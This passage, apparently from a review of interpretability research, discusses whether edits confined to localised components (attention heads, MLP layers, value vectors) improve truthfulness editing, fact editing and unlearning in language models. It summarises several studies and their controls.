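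The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits. They trained a small update to favour true answers over false ones, but allowed it to act only through chosen heads. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as fine-tuning without that restriction. At random sets of 16 heads, it often worked just as well. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five matched the unrestricted result, and none of those five had an accurate classifier.

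A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that location to produce it. Success establishes neither precision nor recall. A failed edit is also weak evidence, since the random heads in the first experiment failed only because of how Wang and Veitch had edited them. A fairer test compares the best available edit at the proposed location with the best edits at random locations of the same size. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may be special in some other way. The experiment also covers only one model and one broad behaviour.

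### Editing the lookup instead of the read-out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) reports the strongest results in support of localisation. It distinguishes components that look up a fact, which add information about the subject to the residual stream, from components that extract the fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, may favour the extraction components, so edits guided by them may leave the stored fact intact.

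Guo and colleagues edited facts about which sport an athlete plays in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activity and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. For the CounterFact dataset, they used path patching to find the MLPs that supply information to the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the selected weights. For comparison, they also fine-tuned weights chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random, as well as all MLPs and the entire model.

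When the researchers assigned new sports to 16 or 64 athletes, only the lookup edits carried over usefully to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy was more than 40% above that of the other selections. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. On CounterFact, lookup edits also held up best under rewording and multiple-choice questions, and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts than the other selections.

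The advantage of tighter locations depends on the task. When Guo and colleagues edited a model to associate every athlete in one sport with golf, most selections of components did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the smaller groups of athletes, because retraining restored the original answers too easily in the golf task and hardly at all on CounterFact. The analysis also took manual work for each dataset.

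The lookup selection produced better edits because it included different weights, not because it was tighter. It consists of MLP layers and had as many trainable parameters as the selections made by causal tracing, attribution patching and chance. Its advantage remained when the researchers controlled for the exact number of weights changed.

### Erasing knowledge from known weights

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model while keeping everything else. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested localised unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, after training both models on questions about fictitious authors. Three localisation methods each selected 10% of the value vectors (the vectors that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream) for retraining. The main score was the area under a curve of knowledge retained against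 knowledge forgotten. Random selections scored higher than the best localisation method in both models (0.529 against 0.525 in Llama, and 0.582 against 0.542 in OLMo).

These methods may have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge in a random 10% of the vectors. They then tried to erase it by changing either those vectors or a different 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, changing the right vectors rather than the wrong ones made no significant difference, with every p-value above 0.3. With one method in Llama, the score was 0.619 for edits to the right vectors and 0.625 for edits to the wrong ones. Each comparison used only five runs, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

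Editing the wrong vectors can still work because the neurons' outputs are added together. Suppose two neurons are equally active on a question, and training added a change d to the first neuron's value vector. Subtracting d from the second neuron's value vector cancels the change for that question. It also alters the output wherever the second neuron is active without the first, but training that can adjust thousands of vectors may find a combination that largely avoids this side effect.

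Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They planted invented personal details in known weights of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using a separate 5% of the eligible weights for each group of people. With 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorise the details well enough. They then measured whether unlearning methods mainly changed the weights that held the details to be erased. Their score, which they call localisation precision, is an AUROC.

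For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest ordinary method, had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance, but still reduced the share of answer tokens that matched the memorised address to 17.7%. A method restricted to the correct weights had an AUROC of 0.915 and reduced the share to 1.6%. After further training on other personal details, the restricted method also leaked the fewest erased email addresses in both models. On phone numbers in the smaller model, however, SimNPO did better, leaving 1.7% of tokens matching compared with 6.3% for the restricted method. The two methods were equally resistant to leaks of phone and driver's licence numbers.

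Better location may not explain the advantage on email addresses, because the method with the correct weights also had a different training objective from SimNPO and could change fewer weights. Boglioni and colleagues did not test the same objective on a random set of weights of equal size. Lee and colleagues included such a control, but their scores don't measure whether erased knowledge returns after further training. Combining the random control with the leak test would show whether the correct location makes erasure more durable.

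Output scores alone can't establish whether tighter locations make better edits, because a model can stop giving an answer while keeping the knowledge behind it. Lee and colleagues cite *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which found that current unlearning methods mostly change how a model retrieves knowledge, not the value vectors that store it.

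### Locations that move during training

A location that is correct before an edit can be out of date by the end of it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while fine-tuning all the weights. The connections that mattered to a task changed substantially, even on a gender task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Attention components changed much more than MLPs. A researcher who freezes everything outside the original circuit may freeze components that would otherwise have taken over the task.

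This may help explain why localised methods seem to work better for facts than for other abilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that most reported successes involve factual knowledge, which depends mainly on the more stable MLPs. However, a circuit's movement when all weights can change doesn't show that training it in place would work less well. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the location of knowledge as only one factor in choosing which weights to update, and considers whether that choice should change during unlearning.
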